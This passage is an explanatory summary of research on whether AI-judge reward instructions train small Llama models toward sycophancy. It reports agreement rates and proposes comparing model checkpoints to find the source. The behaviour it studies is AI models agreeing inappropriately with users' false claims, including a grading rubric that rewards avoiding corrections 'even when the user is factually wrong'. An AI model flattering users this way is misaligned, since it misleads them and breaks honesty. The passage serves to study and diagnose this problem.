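Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could teach a model to agree with users without any human ratings. They picked 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write instructions for grading replies by each one. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but under the instructions for "social harmony", the judge was to reward replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They also had Claude write instructions favouring the opposite of each value, then trained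 a small Llama model on each set.

The researchers chose 20 values that were likely to favour agreement, then trained some models to show these values and others to show the opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. But with 20 values picked at random, the gap was in one direction for some values and in the other direction for the rest.

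The most informative figure may be the 37.9% for a neutral judge. The choice of instructions changed the result by only a few points, so the small model's tendency to agree must have come mostly from something else. It could have come from Meta's earlier post-training, or from the human writing in its pre-training, in which people often agree to be polite. Williams and Carroll also consider it unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pre-training.

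Everything a model does comes from its training in some sense, so the training-artifact explanation risks being true by definition unless someone separates these sources. It is more useful when limited to the signal in post-training, which a developer can change. A developer that keeps a copy of its model after each stage could test this explanation by sending the same false claims to the copies saved after pre-training, after training on example replies, and after reinforcement learning. If agreement rises sharply at the last stage, the reward is the cause. If agreement is already high after pre-training, an unbiased reward would not be enough, and the developer would have to reward well-founded disagreement.
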